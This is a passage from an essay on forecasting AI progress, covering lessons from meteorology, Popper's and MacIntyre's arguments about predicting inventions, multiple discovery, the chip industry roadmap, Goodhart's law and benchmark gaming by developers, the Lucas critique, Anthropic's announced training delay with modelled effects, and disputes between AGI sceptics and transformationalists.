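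Training compute, which Steinhardt also mentions, is a closer match for carbon dioxide because both are inputs that researchers can measure in fixed units. However, physics connects carbon dioxide to warming, whereas the link between compute and AI capabilities comes from curves fitted to data. Keeling's record has also continued for 68 years, while METR stopped adding to its chart after 14 months.

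### What AI forecasters have adopted from meteorology

AI forecasters have adopted most of meteorology's statistical tools. Tournaments, expert panels and Nguyen and Fithian's study all use Brier scores. Groups such as the AI Futures Project run thousands of simulations with different inputs, much as meteorologists run ensembles. These simulations usually vary the numbers within one model, so they can't reveal an error in the model's structure. Meteorologists can also compare models from rival centres and check daily whether an ensemble's spread matches its errors.

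AI forecasting has no permanent body that scores every major forecast against the same baselines and publishes the results each year. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel comes closest, but it scores people's answers rather than competing models of AI progress. Sarma and colleagues want independent organisations to do this work. If AI advances quickly, they want it done far more often than once a year, in a way closer to financial trading than to traditional technology forecasting.

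Long records of AI progress are also hard to keep. ECMWF publishes the same set of charts every year so that readers can compare them, but AI tests become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86 percent in 2023, after which leading models' scores were too close together for the test to distinguish them. Developers can also train their models for a test or influence how it is made. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score.

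AI forecasters have made the least progress in tracing errors to their causes. Researchers investigating the 2014 European forecast could rerun it with one region corrected. When the AI Futures Project's model missed the acceleration at Anthropic, the project's forecasters also looked for the reason, but they could not rerun 2026 for comparison.

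## Can inventions be predicted, and do forecasts change them?

Unlike the weather, technology depends on what people invent, and its inventors and funders read forecasts. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can predict an invention, because anyone who could describe it would already have invented it. A forecast can also come true or fail because people act on it, an effect forecasters call *reflexivity*.

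### Popper and the wheel

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history. He was attacking theories such as Marxism that claim to derive the future from laws of historical development, which he called historicism. The argument has five steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
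3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Historians therefore can't have a predictive theory like those of physics.
5. Historicism aims at such a theory, so it fails.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. Popper's short defence of it was that people can't anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow. He admitted that this was not a proof. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post that quotes his preface, he claimed to have proved elsewhere that no scientist or calculating machine can scientifically predict its own future results. If a machine could work out now what it will discover next year, it would already have made the discovery.

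The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre lectured on unpredictability in human affairs in 1972 and later gave the argument its best-known example in *After Virtue* (1981). In it, someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, spokes and hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it by describing it.

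The example works because the prediction includes the design. Most technology forecasts describe only what an invention will do. MacIntyre's forecaster could have predicted, without inventing anything, that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people who foresaw television in the early 20th century without knowing how to make a set. It also points out a logical gap in step 2. Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge that nobody has yet, but this definition doesn't show how much of the future depends on such knowledge. Similarly, students don't know the answers to questions they can't answer, but that doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

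Mathematics provides a counterexample. Once Bernhard Riemann had stated his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859, anyone could forecast the date of a proof without knowing any of its steps. The mathematician Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's model Claude proved it in November 2026, and Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that their proof originally ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Such forecasts can still be far off. The AI researchers in the survey that Todd cites had expected AI to solve a problem of this importance in about 2054.

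AGI resembles the Riemann hypothesis in this respect, because people define AGI by what it can do. Popper's argument is more damaging to forecasts of what people will use AI for, because some of those uses depend on ideas that nobody has had yet. Popper did accept social predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and he objected only to the extent that new knowledge could change the outcome.

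### Forecasting a rate without the inventions

In 1975, Gordon Moore forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every two years. He did not need to foresee that manufacturers would eventually print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light, which they produce by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Farmer and Lafond's cost model likewise contains no information about how engineers will make solar modules cheaper.

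When progress comes from many inventions, a forecaster can be wrong about each one and still get the total roughly right. If a year's improvement is the sum of 100 independent advances of similar size, its relative variation is a tenth of that of a single advance, because relative variation shrinks with the square root of the number of advances. Variation in AI progress may average out less, because one advance, reasoning models, raised scores on many tests at once.

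Popper would have replied that a trend, unlike a law, depends on conditions. He warned that a trend that had lasted for centuries could change within a decade. His example was population growth, for which the 1960 "doomsday" curve eventually proved badly wrong. Forecasters can still extrapolate, but his warning means they should ask which conditions keep a trend going.

Those conditions also affect when particular inventions appear. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on 14 February 1876. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. If several people reach the same idea at about the same time, its arrival probably depends less on one person's genius than on the tools and knowledge available to everyone.

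It is tempting to conclude that these inventions were inevitable, but chance explains much of the pattern. The sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 multiple discoveries and found that two people had made 179 of them, three had made 51 and four had made 17. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared these numbers with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of k successes when the average is μ:

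P(k) = μᵏe^(−μ)/k!

With 1,000 possible discoveries and an average of one discoverer each, the formula predicts 184 discoveries with two discoverers, 61 with three and 15 with four, close to Merton's figures. It also predicts that 368 will have no discoverer. Multiple discovery can therefore occur even if people miss more than a third of what they could have found.

Inventions become more predictable as more people look for them. If the average number of discoverers per invention rises to three, the share of inventions that everyone misses falls to 5 percent. Several large AI companies work on the same problems, so if one overlooks a method, another has a good chance of finding it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI had previewed o1. DeepSeek's work wasn't fully independent, because the company already knew that such a model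 was possible. Simultaneous invention also doesn't help much in predicting when someone will develop an idea that nobody is close to, though it suggests that the idea won't depend on one particular person.

### The chip industry's roadmap

Moore's law began as an observation, but Sarma and colleagues describe how the US Semiconductor Industry Association used it as the baseline for a technology roadmap in 1994. Later editions, which companies in Europe and Asia helped write, included tables of the properties that chips would need in each future year. Red cells marked requirements that no known manufacturing method could meet, so the industry was setting dates for inventions that nobody had made.

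A shared schedule helped suppliers coordinate, because a new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and design software from many companies at the same time. A supplier has no customers if it finishes years early, and it loses its orders if it finishes late. Moore said in 1996 that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that a company would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace. In the late 1990s, chipmakers tried to beat the roadmap's dates, and new generations arrived about every two years instead of every three.

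A target like this makes a trend more reliable as long as people keep pursuing it. Suppose random shocks of typical size K affect progress each year. If the shocks accumulate, as in a random walk, the typical forecast error after ten years is about 3.2K (√10 × K), even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. If companies instead make up half of any shortfall each year, the typical error stays below about 1.2K. The roadmap covered technical properties, not prices, which may be why Farmer and Lafond still found transistor costs more volatile than solar costs.

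But the same effort makes the trend weaker evidence about the technology itself. The doublings continued partly because the industry kept hiring more researchers, so the smooth curve didn't show how much harder each doubling became. A forecaster who saw only the curve would have had little warning of when companies would stop being willing to pay. The industry published the last roadmap of this series in 2016. The history of chips is also a poor guide to technologies whose makers have no common schedule.

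AI companies have no such roadmap, but forecasts can still influence how much they build. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it. Investors who believe the scaling laws pay for the computing power that extends the trend in training compute. This effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe how much investors would have spent without the forecasts. Forecasters and AI researchers also share some social circles, so they may persuade one another and then count their agreement as independent evidence.

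### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down when a government uses it for control. His observation is better known as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. AI developers who want high test scores can improve their models in general or prepare them for the test, and the score alone doesn't show which they did.

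Sarma and colleagues give several examples. When researchers hid answer options from MMLU's exam questions, GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing text 57 percent of the time, so it had probably seen some of the questions in training. Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversational style and submitted it to LM Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the answer they prefer, but released a substantially different version to the public. Independent testers often get scores well below those that developers report.

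Goodhart's law can mislead a forecaster who predicts test scores accurately, because scores may keep rising as expected while their connection to useful ability weakens. New questions every month and secret test sets make this less likely, but developers can still concentrate on the kinds of task that tests contain.

Moore's law survived as a target for so long because transistors are useful in themselves, so companies that tried to meet it mostly had to produce what their customers wanted. Chip labels such as "3-nanometre" have become less reliable. They once referred to the size of a chip's features, but even the most closely spaced wires on a 3-nanometre chip are more than 20 nanometres apart.

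Forecasters may soon face this problem with pretraining loss, one of their best measures. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity to pace AI development. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss, so a loss of 0.76 is a perplexity of about 2.1. If a government limited how fast perplexity could fall, developers would have a reason to shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which can improve a model while barely changing its loss. Pretraining loss would then be a worse guide to capability than it is today.

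### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why a model that fits past data well can give bad advice about a new policy. His best-known target was the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expect:

unemployment = normal rate − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

If people expect 2 percent inflation and get 4 percent, unemployment falls by one percentage point. A statistician with data from such years might tell the government that it can keep unemployment one point lower by accepting 4 percent inflation permanently. Once the government tries this, people come to expect 4 percent and unemployment returns to normal. The statistician measured a real relationship, but it held only while people expected the old policy.

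The data behind AI trends come almost entirely from a period when developers could train any model they could afford and use it for research immediately. Extending those trends is reasonable if the rules stay the same. Using them to predict the effect of a limit on computing power is riskier, because developers who ran short of it would put more work into efficiency. The limit would probably slow progress by less than the past relationship between computing power and capability implies.

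Lucas wanted economists to build models from things that a policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences. The growth models described earlier are a similar attempt. They include how quickly ideas get harder to find, which a law can't change, unlike the number of chips a company uses. That rate is among the least certain quantities in the models.

### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Amodei may extend the delay. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had already given the speed of recent progress as a reason to slow down.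 Reflexivity worked against the trend in this case, since fast progress was part of the reason the head of an AI company chose to slow its work.

A trend line fitted to earlier models doesn't account for this decision, so forecasters need a model of how AI is developed to estimate the decision's effects. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for the delay and for two waiting periods, during which a company cannot use a new model to make future models more capable. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days.

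| Choice | What comes later | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

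The pretraining delay has such a small effect largely because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher than 2–3 days. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that the waits last throughout the rapid phase of AI progress. The longer wait is meant to start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Lucas's objection applies here too, because companies would adapt to the rule, for instance by describing more of their work as safety research, which Anthropic exempts from its own 14-day wait.

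If METR's time horizon doubles every 131 days, a six-week delay to all progress would leave it about 20 percent below the trend on any given date, and a delay of two or three days would leave it 1 or 2 percent below. Neither delay would be visible in the record, because both gaps are far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's recent estimates.

The trend also includes earlier interruptions. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Someone who extends the trend assumes that such pauses will stay about as common and as short as they have been. That assumption would fail under Lifland's preferred policy of pausing AI research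 as soon as possible and negotiating an international slowdown lasting many years.

MacIntyre thought that people can't predict their own choices before making them, though an observer sometimes can. In this case outsiders had some warning. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's stock market filing of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. It also complains that outsiders can't check how much has changed, because nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. But it accepts that something did change, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

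Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what people do, so it is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. Forecasters can account for this by making a separate forecast for each choice, as climate scientists do for different levels of emissions. To produce a single date, they still need to estimate the probability of each choice, which means forecasting politics and business more than technology.

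### Is the dispute about history?

Fisher and Severini argue that people who disagree about whether AGI will transform society mostly disagree about how technology changes over time, and that technical knowledge can't settle the matter. They call the two sides transformationalists and sceptics. Each side has to decide whether a machine can be intelligent, how anyone would know, and how far ahead it makes sense to forecast. Each also has to decide whether progress will accelerate because innovation outpaces the obstacles it meets, or stagnate because the obstacles multiply faster.

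Long extrapolations of progress are much older than computers. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal output and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil's forecasts have a similar shape. Sceptics also extrapolate from curves. In 2005 Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent critic, fitted a sigmoid to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of the population. In the United States, internet use has reached about 92 percent and is still rising.

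Fisher and Severini doubt that expert surveys avoid the problem. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used surveys instead of Kurzweil's arguments, but about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the survey organisers had run. Many respondents may have absorbed the same ideas about accelerating progress.

An empirical forecaster could answer that Adams and Modis made numerical predictions, so anyone can now see that both were wrong. People with opposite theories of history can agree on a test, state their probabilities and compare scores. They can forecast which tasks a system will complete without agreeing on what intelligence is. They can also use the returns to research to measure how innovation fares against obstacles, although present estimates are poor.

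Fisher and Severini say that transformationalists must show, among other things, that technology will keep progressing exponentially. It is fair to ask this of Kurzweil, who considered the outcome inevitable. Someone who gives AGI a 40 percent chance by 2050 has to show much less, since the trend needs to last only until then, and even that can be less likely than not. Fisher and Severini agree that this weaker, probabilistic position is easier to defend.

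Their argument is more convincing for forecasts about distant dates, which the two sides of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament failed to persuade each other about. Scores can discredit a theory about next year's models fairly quickly, but people who disagree about 2050 may have to rely for decades on different readings of the past.

Fisher and Severini also expect belief in AGI to reinforce itself, because companies and governments that think it is coming will race to build it first. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. A forecast of AGI could then score well partly because the people who believed it had the money to make it come true.
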